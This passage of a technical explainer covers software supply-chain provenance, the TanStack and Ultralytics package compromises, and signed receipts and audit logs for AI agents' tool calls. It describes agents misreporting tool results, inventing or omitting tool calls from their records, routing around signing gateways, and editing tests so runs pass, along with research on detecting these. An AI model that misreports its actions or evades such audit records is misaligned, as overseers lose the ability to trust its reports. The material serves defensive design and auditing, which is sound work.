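The investigator hashes the package from the server and compares the result with the digest under `subject`. If they match, `gitCommit` identifies the source commit the job started from. If Fixer deleted the access check in an earlier commit, the investigator can find that commit by following the chain of parent commits, and can use `invocationId` to find the build log.

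Some fields deserve more trust than others. The builder's ID stands for everything the customer has to trust to run the build faithfully, including the platform's hardware and staff. The project's developers control the external parameters, so the customer has to check them against expected values. The list of dependencies may be incomplete. For example, if `release.yml` downloads and runs a script from a website, the record should list the script but might not.

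No field identifies Fixer. SLSA permits extra fields, so the company could add one for the agent's session. Like the session claim in an OIDC token, that field would need a reliable source.

### Three levels of build security

Two records with identical fields can offer very different protection, depending on how hard it is to forge them. SLSA's *Build*, an overview of the requirements for build systems, defines three levels:

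| Level | What the build system must do | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Produce provenance, which may be unsigned | Against mistakes, such as building from a commit that isn't in the official repository |
| 2 | Run on a hosted platform that generates and signs the provenance | Against tampering after the build |
| 3 | Also isolate builds from one another and keep the signing secret away from the build steps | Against tampering during the build |

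At SLSA level 1, anyone who alters the package can write a new record to match. At level 2, an attacker who swaps the package after the build can't sign a matching record from outside the platform, although code that runs inside the build may still be able to. Level 2 requires some control against tampering by the project's own build steps but sets no minimum strength for it.

Level 3 requires that build steps have no access to the secret that signs the provenance, because steps such as installing dependencies and running tests may run third-party code. The platform must also generate or verify the provenance fields itself, except that the build may supply the digest of its own output. This exception lets a malicious build step submit the digest of a malicious file, but that step could just as easily have put the malicious code into the real package.

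GitHub projects can work towards SLSA level 3 by calling a shared workflow instead of writing their own. According to SLSA, the customer then has to trust whoever controls the shared workflow.

### What npm and PyPI sign, and what installers check

Before a registry accepts a new version of a package, it has to check that the uploader has permission. Projects have traditionally used an API token, which is a long-lived password for programs. Anyone who steals the token can use it from any computer. With trusted publishing, a project instead tells the registry which workflow may publish its releases. When the workflow runs, it presents an OIDC token and receives short-lived permission to upload.

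PyPI, the main registry for Python code, introduced trusted publishing in April 2023, and npm made it generally available in July 2025. In the October survey *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*, Nesbitt (2026) notes that under trusted publishing the workflow's identity becomes the publishing credential, so anyone who takes over the workflow can publish a malicious release. Registries can also identify the workflow too loosely. npm originally tied its settings to a repository's name rather than its ID. After a report on the problem, npm began expiring settings not validated within 48 hours.

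The two registries attach different evidence to a release made this way:

| | npm | PyPI |
|---|---|---|
| Usual evidence | SLSA provenance, plus a publish attestation signed by the registry | A publish attestation for each file |
| Main claim | Which source and workflow produced the package, and that npm published it | Which trusted publisher uploaded the file |
| Signature check during installation | Only with extra configuration | Missing or incomplete in pip, the standard installer |
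| Digest check against a lockfile | Automatic if the project has a lockfile | Requires extra steps in pip |

npm limits provenance to builds on GitHub and GitLab. It has also accepted CircleCI, another build service, as a trusted publisher since April 2026, but those releases have no provenance. PyPI projects can add SLSA provenance to the usual publish attestation. However, PyPI (2026) labels a release "full provenance" if every file has an attestation of either type, so a release with this label may have no SLSA build record.

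The last two rows of the table come from *Package managers have an integrity problem* (Ryan, 2026), which tested 25 package managers against a simulated compromised registry. The registry inserted malicious code into packages but had no access to private signing keys. Only Go's package manager checked signatures by default. Most users of npm and pip therefore get little direct protection from the signatures, although investigators can still use them.

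A lockfile, which records the exact versions and often the digests of a project's dependencies, offers different protection. *Signing is for the bad days* (Nesbitt, 2026) explains that a digest in a lockfile can show that a file hasn't changed since the project recorded it, but not that it was the right file. If Alice's company first recorded a dependency after an attacker had replaced it, npm would require the attacker's version.

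npm's *Verifying registry signatures* describes a separate command, `npm audit signatures`, which users run after installing packages. By then, a malicious install script may already have run. npm 12, released in July 2026, skips dependencies' install scripts unless the project has approved them, according to Trent (2026), in *npm, PyPI, and Registry Changes You Should Actually Use in 2026*. An agent that runs `npm install` gets the same defaults as a person, so the company should build the signature check into its release process instead of relying on each agent to remember it.

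Routinely checking registry signatures wouldn't detect every stolen credential. A registry's signature shows that a file matches what somebody uploaded, and the registry signs a thief's upload the same way it signs a genuine one.

### How malicious TanStack packages got valid provenance

On 11 May 2026, an attacker published two malicious versions of each of 42 packages from TanStack, a group of open-source JavaScript libraries. All 84 versions had valid attestations. Security Boulevard's *The TanStack Breach and the Fragility of Trusted Code* (2026) reports that the attacker published them between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC.

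SLSA describes three weaknesses that the attacker used in sequence:

1. **An unsafe trigger.** The attacker made a fork of TanStack's Router repository and opened a pull request from it. A workflow called `bundle-size.yml` used the `pull_request_target` trigger, which ran the attacker's code with the main repository's privileges.
2. **A shared cache.** This code put malicious files into a cache of packages, under the key that the release workflow would later look up. GitHub shares caches between workflows with different triggers, so the release workflow loaded the malicious files.
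3. **An exposed token.** The release workflow had permission to request an OIDC token. The attacker's code read the token from the memory of the program running the job, then used it to publish directly to npm.

The attacker didn't need to change TanStack's main branch. *TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back* (Kurmi, 2026) describes one of the release runs, which began after a legitimate push to that branch. The tests failed, so the workflow skipped its publishing step, but the malicious code had already taken the token and published the packages itself.

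The malicious code also used the token to get a signing certificate from Fulcio, then wrote and signed an in-toto statement. The provenance that Kurmi reproduces lists the correct repository, the main branch, `release.yml` and a GitHub-hosted builder. These details were true because the code was running in that job. A customer would naturally but wrongly conclude that the package contained what TanStack's developers had told the workflow to build.

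The packages themselves looked unusual. Kurmi compared a clean version of one package with a compromised version and found that the file count had risen from 101 to 124 and the unpacked size from about 0.9 to 3.2 megabytes. A single added file accounted for most of the increase in size.

That file contained a worm, a program that spreads by itself. It stole passwords and tokens from the computers where it ran and used them to publish infected versions of other packages. It also installed hooks in Claude Code to survive a restart. The worm infected more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral and the automation company UiPath.

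### Level 2 provenance, reported as level 3

Kurmi reported that the packages had "valid SLSA Build Level 3 provenance attestations", and several other reports made the same claim. SLSA responded that the attestations were valid but that npm's built-in provenance reaches only level 2. A record's level depends on how well the build platform protects the build and the signing identity, not on whether the record uses SLSA's format. The confusion seems common. OWASP's talk *From 0 to SLSA Level 3* says that most teams mean level 2 when they say "SLSA".

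The SLSA project says a platform meeting level 3 would have stopped this attack. Its requirements cover the route the attacker took, though the project has an interest in defending its highest level. A level 3 platform must prevent one build from putting false entries into a cache that another build uses. With separate caches, the malicious files would not have reached TanStack's release job. The platform must also keep its signing secrets away from the build, so that malicious code in the job can't sign its own provenance.

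Level 3 wouldn't have fixed the unsafe trigger, which is outside SLSA's scope. An attacker could use the same mistake to steal an ordinary publishing token and upload a package without level 3 provenance. Customers would be protected only if their software rejected such packages. After the attack, TanStack removed the trigger, pinned the outside components of its workflows to exact commits and added automatic scans for unsafe workflow settings.

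### Two batches of malicious Ultralytics releases

In December 2024, before the TanStack attack, an attacker compromised Ultralytics, a popular Python package for computer vision, and obtained valid attestations through a poisoned cache. Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024) dates the first two malicious versions to 4 and 5 December and the start of a second batch to 7 December.

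The first batch of malicious files had attestations. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) explains that these attestations and Sigstore's logs showed that the project's own GitHub workflow had published the files. The malicious code therefore must have been in the source repository or been added during the build. Investigators later traced it to the build cache.

The second batch had no publish attestations and no matching activity in the source repository. The attacker had uploaded it with an old API token that the project had never revoked, possibly from before it adopted trusted publishing. Without the attestations, investigators would have had more trouble separating the four releases, and might have looked for one cause, fixed the workflow and left the token active.

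PyPI expected this kind of token theft to become less effective once installation tools recorded each project's normal provenance and noticed when it was missing. Ryan's test shows that pip still lacked such a check almost two years later. Since November 2026, PyPI's website has displayed warnings when provenance changes or is lost. Such a warning could have alerted someone who looked at the page to the second Ultralytics batch, but not to the first, whose provenance was normal.

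Stolen API tokens remain a problem. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes malicious releases of the packages LiteLLM and Telnyx after an API token leaked through a compromised dependency. A project that moves to trusted publishing should also revoke its old tokens.

After the Ultralytics attack, PyPI also advised projects to avoid `pull_request_target` and shared caches in their release process. TanStack was using both when it was attacked 17 months later.

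### Testing four checks

Agents can cause harmful releases without any attacker. Suppose Fixer makes two separate mistakes. First, it deletes the access check from the shop's source code. Later, Alice asks it to speed up releases, and it edits `release.yml` to download a ready-made tool from a website and run it without checking its digest. Four possible checks would respond as follows:

| Check | TanStack's malicious packages | Deleted access check | Unsafe download in the build |
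|---|---|---|---|
| Expected builder, repository and workflow | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Source attestations | Probably pass | Show whether the commit had the required review | Show whether the edit had the required review |
| Alert on publishing from a failed run | Alert, after publication | No alert if the run succeeds | No alert if the run succeeds |
| Independent rebuild | Different package | Same package | Same package if the download hasn't changed |

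**The expected builder.** A customer's software can require provenance from a particular platform, repository and workflow. According to SLSA, TanStack's malicious packages would have passed this check, since the attacker worked inside the expected workflow. The check is more useful against packages built elsewhere, including a release that Fixer built with its own new workflow. But if Fixer edits the existing `release.yml` on the main branch, the check still passes because the file's path stays the same.

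**Source attestations**, added in version 1.2 of SLSA, record how a commit entered a repository, including who was involved and whether the project's review rules were met. TanStack would probably have passed a check of these records, because the malicious code came from the cache and the main branch was untouched. The records are more useful for Fixer's mistakes, because the company could refuse to release any commit that a person had not reviewed, including changes to the build instructions.

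The rule has to specify who counts as a reviewer. If Alice assigns the task and then approves Fixer's change herself, the record may show two accounts even though only one person was involved. A second agent's approval would add another account but no human review. Even a proper review record can't show that the reviewer noticed the missing access check.

Checking all this for every dependency would take a lot of work, so SLSA defines a verification summary, in which a trusted verifier checks the separate attestations and signs one overall result. Customers can check this summary instead, but they depend on the verifier's rules.

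Both workflow runs that published malicious TanStack packages ended in failure. SLSA estimates that an alert for packages published by a failed run would have detected the attack within minutes. Ordinary provenance checks don't cover whether a run succeeded, so the project would have to set up the alert itself. An attacker could avoid the alert by letting the tests finish normally before publishing.

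For Fixer, the alert depends on the quality of the tests. If no test covers the access check, the run succeeds. If Fixer can edit the tests or tell the workflow to ignore failures, a successful run is even weaker evidence.

**Independent rebuilding.** Another party can build the same commit on its own machines and compare the result with the published package. TanStack's poisoned cache wouldn't have affected those machines, so the rebuilt package would have lacked the worm. Customers could also install the rebuilt package and avoid the original build system.

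The comparison is useful only if the build is reproducible, meaning the same source always gives exactly the same file. A build that writes the current time into the package is not reproducible, because every run produces a new digest. A build that calls an AI model to generate code would often not be reproducible either, since the model's output may vary between runs. The company can avoid this variation by having the agent commit its generated code before the build starts, so both builders use the same text.

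Independent checks can work across a whole ecosystem, as they do in Go. Go's module proxy constructs packages from source, other parties can reproduce them, and a shared database of digests ensures that everyone receives the same file. Debian uses a related approach, according to Nesbitt. It builds packages on its own machines from source that approved packagers upload, so users don't have to trust a program built on a packager's laptop. However, this approach doesn't provide a second build to compare with the first.

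Rebuilding wouldn't reveal that Fixer deleted the access check, because both builders would compile the same altered source. It could also miss the unsafe download. If the website gives both builders the same malicious tool, they may produce the same malicious package. A mismatch would appear only if the tool changed between the two builds or behaved differently on the second machine.

A level 3 platform would limit the harm from some mistakes in Fixer's build instructions. If Fixer let pull requests and releases share a cache, the platform would have to stop one from poisoning the other. It wouldn't have to block the unsafe download, because SLSA allows a project to define a risky build. The downloaded tool couldn't reach the signing secret, but it could alter the package before the platform signed the provenance. The company could reduce this risk by requiring a person to approve every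 change to `release.yml` and by having the workflow reject any downloaded tool whose digest doesn't match the approved one.

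## Signed receipts for tool calls and other actions

In the last step of the bug fix, Fixer calls a deployment tool that puts the new package on the company's servers. Provenance doesn't cover this step, because the call creates no new file. The same is true when an agent sends an email, deletes a database record or pays an invoice. In these cases, the signed evidence has to be a receipt, which describes the action.

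### What a receipt should contain

Suppose Alice has given Fixer a separate grant to deploy the shop. Before signing, the receipt for the call might look like this:

```
{
  "action": "deploy",
  "parameters": {
    "package_sha256": "7be1...",
    "server": "shop-live"
  },
  "time": "2026-12-05T10:20:00Z",
  "agent": "fixer-laptop-12, session s-4471",
  "principal": "alice",
  "authorisation": "grant-83",
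  "result": {
    "ran": true,
    "succeeded": true,
    "output_sha256": "c90e..."
  }
}
```

The receipt's parameters include the package digest, which matches the one in the provenance, so an investigator can trace the package back to the source code with the missing access check. A receipt containing only the word "deploy" wouldn't allow this. Yet Zhao notes that a September 2026 draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, requires audit records to name the action but doesn't require details such as an email's recipient.

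The authorisation field is an unverified claim until someone checks it against the records of the server that issued the grant. For one of Zhao's invented emails, the agent's log lists a grant. The authorisation server recorded a user approving that grant for the same recipient and attachment digest, and the mail gateway recorded the delivery four seconds later. An auditor can accept this approval because three separate systems wrote matching records.

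The result should distinguish a call that never ran from one that ran and failed. *Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) uses two flags for this. If the deployment tool rejects a request because the server's name is missing, nothing has changed, but if it crashes halfway, it may already have replaced some of the shop's files. Refused requests need receipts too, because a series of refusals may be the first sign that an agent is misbehaving.

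### Putting the fields in one byte order

Like Rossoctl's agent cards, receipts need a standard layout before signing. In JSON, `{"a":1,"b":2}` and `{"b":2,"a":1}` contain the same data but have different digests, so a signature for one won't verify for the other.

willamhou, in *How I Built Cryptographic Signing for Every AI Agent Tool Call*, chose RFC 8785, a published standard that sorts the field names, removes spaces and fixes the format of numbers. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for checking agents' permissions on a separate machine, also sorts the names and removes spaces so that both sides work with identical bytes. Alternatively, the signer can send the exact bytes it signed along with the signature, which leaves the recipient nothing to rearrange.

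### Who signs the receipt

The value of a receipt depends on what the signer could observe and whether it had a reason to misreport it.

| Signer | What a valid receipt shows | How the record could still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The agent or the software that runs it | The signer described this call | The software invents a call, or the call never reaches the tool |
| A gateway between agent and tool | This request and reply passed through the gateway | The tool gives a false reply, or the agent goes around the gateway |
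| The service that receives the call | The service reports that this request arrived and had this result | The service makes a false report |
| The agent and a decision service together | The agent made this request and the decision service gave this answer | The action never happens, or happens differently |

### Receipts from the agent's side

Signet, willamhou's open-source tool, signs tool calls made through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. A developer adds Signet to the agent's program, where it signs each call with an Ed25519 key and puts the receipt in an extra field of the request. Tools that don't recognise the field ignore it. By willamhou's estimate, a laptop can make about 70,000 such signatures a second, while an agent makes perhaps ten tool calls in that time.

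A Signet receipt shows that the agent requested an action, not that the tool carried it out. The agent also supplies its name and its owner's name, and nobody else checks them. An attacker who controls the agent's program could sign calls that never happened or make calls without signing them. Signet is therefore most useful when the company trusts the program and wants a record that others can't edit without being detected. According to *Notarized Agents*, a later version also lets the tool's server sign its response with a separate key.

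*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) addresses a narrower problem, in which the software is trustworthy but the model misreports what it did. In Basu's NabaOS system, the software runs each tool and signs a receipt with a key that the model can't read. If an email search returns three messages and the model reports five, the software can compare the answer with the receipt and warn the user.

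Basu tested this on 1,800 synthetic scenarios in four languages, of which 1,200 contained a planted error. NabaOS detected 91% of the errors, including 94.2% of the invented tool calls, and raised false alarms on 4% of the clean scenarios. It added about 12 milliseconds per response. Querying the model twice and comparing the answers found only 45% of the errors. These figures don't measure resistance to an attacker who controls the software and could therefore sign anything.

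NabaOS signs receipts with HMAC, which uses the same secret key to make and check each code. Anyone who can check a receipt could therefore forge one, so HMAC suits checks inside one system better than disputes between companies. Basu's published formula also omits some fields, including the separate count of results, although Basu writes that changing the count would invalidate the signature. The formula does cover the digest of the tool's output, so a careful checker would recount the results from that output.

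### Receipts from a gateway

A gateway can keep the signing key away from the agent. Maxwell's Epistemic Guard starts each MCP tool as a separate program and passes messages between the tool and the agent. The guard removes the signing secrets from the tool's environment, then signs a receipt for every request and reply.

The receipts were reliable in Maxwell's tests, but matching them to ordinary language was much harder. In a test of 40 calls, Maxwell's gateway correctly distinguished ten normal results, ten reported failures, ten rejected requests and ten crashes. Maxwell also tested whether software could use the receipts to catch false claims in an agent's replies. On 60 live exchanges with two models, the software flagged 25 of 26 unsupported claims, but also 13 of 34 accurate replies.

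Maxwell assumes that the machine's operating system and the gateway are honest. If another program under the same user account can read the gateway's key file, the separation fails. The agent must also have no way to reach its tools except through the gateway. Errico points out that a protocol gateway misses direct web requests, database connections and shell commands. In the example, Fixer could copy the package to the server with a shell command, and the gateway would not sign a receipt for it.

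Errico compares this with putting the signing code inside the agent's software, where it can access the user's original request and any kind of tool call but is easier to bypass. A monitor in the operating system is the hardest to bypass, but its records would be harder to interpret because it detects a network connection or a file being opened rather than an action like "deploy the shop".

### Receipts from the receiving service

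*Notarized Agents* proposes a protocol called Sello, in which the service that receives the call signs the receipt. If Fixer used Sello to call the deployment tool, the steps would be:

1. Fixer presents its access token. The token contains the public encryption key of its owner, here Alice's company, and the token issuer's signature covers that key.
2. The deployment tool checks the token and carries out or refuses the request.
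3. The tool writes a receipt containing digests of the request and the result. It encrypts the receipt with the owner's key and signs the encrypted receipt with its own key.
4. The tool publishes the receipt in a public log.
5. The company searches the log for the token's digest, checks the signatures and inclusion proofs, and decrypts the receipts.

Putting the encryption key in the token prevents a dishonest agent from substituting a different key, which would leave the company with receipts it couldn't read.

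Sello is designed to work even if the agent and the operator who runs its servers are dishonest. Neither has the deployment tool's signing key, so neither can forge the tool's receipts. Sello does assume that services keep their keys safe and that the agent calls at least one honest service. If every service colludes with the operator, they can invent a complete history.

The measured overhead is small. On an Apple M2 laptop, creating a receipt took a median of 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took 0.28 milliseconds, over ten runs of 1,000 receipts. The signed envelope was 467 bytes. The test used a simulated log on the same machine, so these times exclude network delays. A service could publish the receipt after replying to the agent, so that the agent doesn't have to wait.

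A company's gateway can also sign receipts for the messages it accepts from another company's agents. *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (2026) tests this with synthetic workflows. Its verifier rejected all 700 test cases in which a validly signed receipt referred to the wrong message, receiver, policy or state. The paper also warns that a message's presence in a log doesn't prove that the receiver accepted it.

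### Joint signatures on a request and a decision

*Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) proposes AgentBound, a service that decides whether an agent's action may go ahead. It checks the agent's permissions, the owner's signed rules and the target site's description of what the action does, then applies the strictest result. In the paper's example, an agent tries to launch an advertising campaign. Its permissions allow this but the owner's rules call for a review, so AgentBound requires a person's approval.

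The agent signs the receipt first. AgentBound then signs the receipt, the agent's signature and the decision together, so the agent can't later claim that the approval was for a different request, and nobody can replace the decision without invalidating AgentBound's signature. The receipt also identifies the version of each rule, so an auditor can repeat the decision.

Kaul and colleagues trust AgentBound, its keys and the stored rules, but not the agent's judgment of its own actions. They also assume that every important action passes through AgentBound. The advertising site doesn't sign, so a receipt with the decision "permit" doesn't prove that the campaign started. The paper describes a benchmark for the system but reports no detection rates or overhead yet.

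### Signing the web request itself

When an agent calls a service over HTTP, the protocol for web requests, it can attach a signature to the request. The standard for this is RFC 9421, *HTTP Message Signatures* by Backman, Richer and Sporny. Following a sample in wolfSSL's *Signing the Agentic Web*, Fixer's call could look like this, with the digest and signature shortened:

```
POST /v1/deploy HTTP/1.1
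Host: deploy.example.com
Content-Digest: sha-256=:5kQ...=:
Signature-Input: sig1=("@method" "@authority" "@path" "content-digest");
    created=1796466000;keyid="fixer";alg="ed25519"
Signature: sig1=:dHA...=:
```

`Signature-Input` lists, in order, the parts of the request that the signature covers: the method (POST), the host, the path and the digest of the request's body. The deployment tool rebuilds the signed text from these parts and checks it with Fixer's public key. It must also hash the body and compare the result with `Content-Digest`. Systems that relay the request can change unlisted headers without invalidating the signature.

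Anything outside the list is unprotected. The sample covers the path but not the query string, the part of a web address after a question mark. If the deployment tool chose the server from `?server=test`, someone able to alter the request could change the query string to `?server=live` without invalidating the signature. The tool should therefore refuse requests whose signature doesn't cover every part it acts on.

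An attacker could also copy the whole signed request and send it again. In *aiAuthZ*, each message carries a timestamp and a nonce, a random value used only once. The receiving gateway rejects a message if its timestamp is outside a set window, 300 seconds by default, or if it has already seen the nonce. A deployment tool could apply the same checks to signed web requests.

The tool also has to find the right public key. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) proposes a `Signature-Agent` header that helps the recipient find the sender's published keys. But if the company publishes one key for all its agents, the signature identifies the company rather than Fixer's session.

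An encrypted connection protects a request only while it travels, but the service can store a signed request and check it again months later. The stored request shows what the agent asked for but not what happened. RFC 9421 also lets one side ask the other to sign a later message in the exchange, so an agent could ask the deployment tool to sign its reply. Together, the two signed messages would provide much of what a receiver's receipt provides. For MCP tools that run as local programs and don't use HTTP, Signet's extra field can carry the agent's signature instead.

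### Removing one receipt from a chain of three

Like the entries in a signed log, receipts can form a hash chain, in which each one includes the digest of the one before. Suppose Fixer's software writes three receipts for the deployment, with digests shortened to four characters:

| Receipt | Action | Previous digest | Own digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the server's settings | start | 3fa1 |
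| 2 | Deploy shop 2.4.1 | 3fa1 | b07c |
| 3 | Check that the shop is running | b07c | e952 |

Each receipt includes the digest of the previous receipt, and its own digest covers that value along with the rest of its contents. To check the chain, a program recomputes each digest in turn and compares it with the value stored in the next receipt. A prototype in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) works this way and reports the position of the first mismatch.

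Suppose somebody deletes receipt 2 to hide the deployment. Receipt 3 still gives b07c as the previous digest, but the receipt now before it has the digest 3fa1, so the check fails. Changing b07c to 3fa1 in receipt 3 would break that receipt's signature. Someone with the signing key could sign receipt 3 again, but its digest would no longer be e952.

Deleting receipt 3 instead leaves a valid chain. Receipts 1 and 2 still link correctly, and neither shows that a third existed. The company can detect the deletion only if it stored the latest digest, e952, somewhere that whoever deleted the receipt couldn't change. The shortened chain ends in b07c, which doesn't match. The company could use the same comparison to detect that someone had used the key to sign the whole chain again.

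The protection covers only receipts made before the company last lodged a digest. If the company lodges one every hour, somebody could remove up to an hour of recent receipts without detection. willamhou lists storing digests externally as future work for Signet. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) puts digests on a blockchain, a record that many computers maintain jointly, so that companies in a dispute don't have to rely on each other's copies.

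Neither method helps if Fixer's software never writes a receipt for the deployment. The check on the shop would then become the second receipt, with 3fa1 as its previous digest from the beginning:

| Receipt | Action | Previous digest | Own digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the server's settings | start | 3fa1 |
| 2 | Check that the shop is running | 3fa1 | 74d8 |

This chain and the lodged digest, 74d8, are both valid. Numbering the receipts wouldn't help, because the software would number these two 1 and 2.

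Zhao proves the general point by comparing two possible histories, one in which Fixer makes only the recorded calls and one in which it also makes an unrecorded deployment. The receipts, signatures and lodged digests are identical in both, so no check that uses only those records can tell the histories apart.

Keeping a chain takes little time or storage per event. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a measurement of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes for each event. At that size, a run with 1,000 recorded events would need about half a megabyte, and a million such runs a day would need about half a terabyte daily. Larger signatures would add to this.

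### Finding missing actions with a second record

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found actions missing from the records of ordinary software, without any attack. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent three in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply and prompted the model again, but recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Rejections for this or one other reason left tool calls out of the records of 19 of SWE-agent's 28 runs with one of the models, yet the records looked complete.

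Careful reading is an unreliable way to detect altered records. When Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 records, one AI reader flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered copies, but also 42% of the originals. Groups of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the altered copies.

Comparing the agent's own record with outside logs worked much better. Dai and colleagues used one program to log the traffic between the agent's software and the model, and another to record the processes the agent started and the files it changed. An item found only in the outside logs suggested that the agent had omitted it, and an item found only in the agent's record suggested that the agent had invented it.

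This comparison found 64 of 66 planted changes in a test on 84 runs with three coding agents, using rules fixed in advance. It flagged nothing as invented in the 84 unaltered records. It reported omissions in 15 of them, and those calls were in fact missing. The coding tasks took at most seven minutes, so the result may not carry over to agents that work for days with many outside services. The comparison also depends on the agent being unable to reach the model or change the log by another route.

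Receiver receipts could provide a second record of actions on outside services. If Fixer's software omits the deployment from its record, the deployment tool's receipt still shows it. The company can regularly compare the receipts with Fixer's record and investigate any receipt without a matching entry.

This works only if each service signs receipts and publishes its key in a place the company can trust, and if the log returns every matching receipt. A log that holds 20 matching receipts could return only ten, each with a valid inclusion proof, and the company wouldn't notice that the others were missing. *Notarized Agents* suggests three remedies: a signed statement from the log that its answer is complete, a search of the entire log, or copies in several independent logs.

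Sello uses Sigstore's Rekor as its reference log, but Rekor v2 has no search index and provides no time of its own. Sello needs the index to look up the token's digest, and the log's time to decide whether a service signed before or after its key stopped being trusted.

Some actions, such as Fixer deleting a file on Alice's laptop, never reach a service that could sign a receipt. If Fixer finds an old password in a settings file and uses that instead of its token, the service may file the receipt under another identity or produce none. A lack of receipts therefore doesn't prove that Fixer did nothing.

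### Private data in receipts

A detailed receipt can expose sensitive data. For example, if an agent searches a clinic's records for a patient, the search terms in the receipt may reveal the patient's name and illness. Signet stores the full parameters by default but has a mode that stores only their digest. *Notarized Agents* always uses digests for the request and the result.

A digest doesn't hide a value that people can guess. Someone who suspects that an agent emailed `press@example.net` can hash that address and compare the result with the digest. Adding a long random value before hashing prevents this, as long as that value stays secret. The company would keep it with the original data and disclose both only to an auditor.

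*Agent Flight Recorder* lets a company disclose one event at a time, so it could show an auditor the deployment without revealing the rest of Fixer's work. Digests also make deletion easier, because the company can erase a customer's data without breaking the chain. But an auditor would then have nothing to compare the digest to, so the company has to decide how long it needs the data as evidence.

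Sello encrypts its receipts, but anyone reading its public log can still see which service signed a receipt and which receipts share a token. A competitor might learn, for example, that one agent calls a payroll service every Friday. If the owner loses the decryption key, nobody can read the old receipts again.

### Signed results that are false

A receipt can prove that a tool returned a certain text, but not that the text is true. Suppose Fixer's last call returns "shop running, all checks passed", but the tool tested only whether the home page loads. The receipt would be genuine even if another page were leaking customer data.

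Basu found that claims NabaOS marked "Fully Verified" were correct 98.7% of the time, and that most of the errors came from tools that had returned wrong data. Maxwell warns that gateways can also sign false information. If a malicious server reports success for an action it never performed, the gateway copies that report accurately and signs it.

Dai and colleagues tested a similar deception by changing the output of a failing software test to a pass before it reached the model or the agent's record. The log of messages to the model also contained the false result, so comparing it with the agent's record did not reveal the change. The separate log of processes still held the test program's exit code, a number that shows whether a program succeeded. The exit code exposed the change in all 11 runs where the test had failed.

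For the shop, the company could have a separate monitor try to open customer data without logging in. That would test whether the data is protected, whereas a signature from the deployment tool would only confirm what the tool reported.

### Working software and proposals

RFC 9421 is a published standard, and wolfSSL describes work to add it to curl, a common program for making web requests. Meunier and Major's method for finding keys is still an IETF draft. Signet and Epistemic Guard are working software that anyone can install, but their availability doesn't show how widely companies use them. Maxwell's gateway can convert its receipts to and from AER-1, a draft format for exchanging receipts between products.

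Sello has a working reference implementation, but *Notarized Agents* reports that no service had adopted it as of May 2026. The paper's author sees no reason yet for a service to issue receipts, and suggests that regulation or payment systems could provide one. AgentBound is at an earlier stage, since Kaul and colleagues had not yet released their code.

Dai and colleagues examined 16 common agent frameworks and found that none kept, by default, a record outsiders could check without trusting the framework itself. Three kept an append-only log, but the frameworks wrote these logs themselves, so outsiders would still have to trust them.

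The company in the example doesn't have to wait for outside services, because it runs the deployment tool itself. It can have the tool sign a receipt for every call, with a key that neither Fixer nor its operators can use, and give the latest digest to a different team for safekeeping.

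## Stolen keys and misused signing permission

Keeping a key away from Fixer and its operators doesn't prevent every misuse. An attacker may still copy the private key or get the signing service to sign with it. *Subvert Trust Controls*, an entry in MITRE ATT&CK's catalogue of attackers' methods, notes that criminals create, acquire or steal signing material, and that each method produces a valid signature.

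If the shop's release key is in an ordinary file on a build server, an attacker who copies it can sign elsewhere without leaving a record. Repairing the server doesn't disable the copy, which works until customers' computers stop trusting the key.

If the key is in a signing service, the attacker can only use the server's permission to request signatures. Suppose the service allows 12 signatures an hour, at least five minutes apart, and the company shuts the attacker out after 30 minutes:

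`12 signatures per hour × 0.5 hours = 6 signatures at most`

This result depends on the five-minute gap. If the service only counted requests in each clock hour, the attacker could get 12 signatures in the first minute, or 24 during an intrusion from 10:45 to 11:15.

| | Stolen key | Stolen or misused permission |
|---|---|---|
| Where the attacker can sign | On any computer | Only through the service |
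| What stops new signatures from working | Recipients stop trusting the key | The company or the service ends the access |
| Record of the signatures | None | The service's log, if somebody has switched it on |
| Signatures already made | Valid until recipients reject them | Valid until recipients reject them |

The company can investigate six signatures one by one, but it still has to find the signed files and get customers to reject them. Even one signed back door may do all the damage the attacker wanted.

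### The malicious library in OpenAI's signing job

On 31 March 2026, attackers published malicious versions of Axios, a popular JavaScript library for making web requests. They had taken over a maintainer's npm account, and Google attributed the attack to a North Korean group, according to The Hacker News (2026). An automated GitHub job that OpenAI used to sign its Mac apps downloaded and ran one of these versions.

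OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) reports that the job had access to a signing certificate and notarisation material. (In accounts like this, "certificate" usually includes the private key.) Notarisation is a separate step in which Apple scans an app for malware, and macOS by default blocks downloaded apps that haven't passed it. OpenAI used the certificate for ChatGPT Desktop, its Atlas browser and two versions of its coding agent, Codex. A thief could have signed a fake Codex that appeared to come from OpenAI. A convincing fake would have been valuable to the thief because developers let Codex run commands on their computers.

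OpenAI concluded that the malware probably hadn't taken the certificate. It based this on when the malware ran, when the job received the certificate, the order of the job's steps, and other factors it didn't name. For instance, malware that finished before the certificate arrived would have found nothing to copy. OpenAI's account gives no times, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

OpenAI also reviewed every notarisation made with the old signing material and found nothing unexpected. This review would reveal a fake app that a thief had submitted to Apple, but not one that a thief had signed but not submitted. A copied key also still works months later, so a lack of misuse in the first days proved little. OpenAI therefore treated the certificate as compromised and replaced it.

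On 10 April, OpenAI announced that it would revoke the old certificate on 8 May, at the end of what it called a 30-day window. Immediate revocation could have made macOS block new downloads and first launches of genuine apps signed with that certificate. OpenAI had stopped new notarisations under the certificate, so macOS would block a newly signed fake unless the user overrode the protection. OpenAI also promised to revoke sooner if it found misuse. The delay seems reasonable given the stop on notarisations, without which a thief would have had four weeks in which a fake app opened normally.

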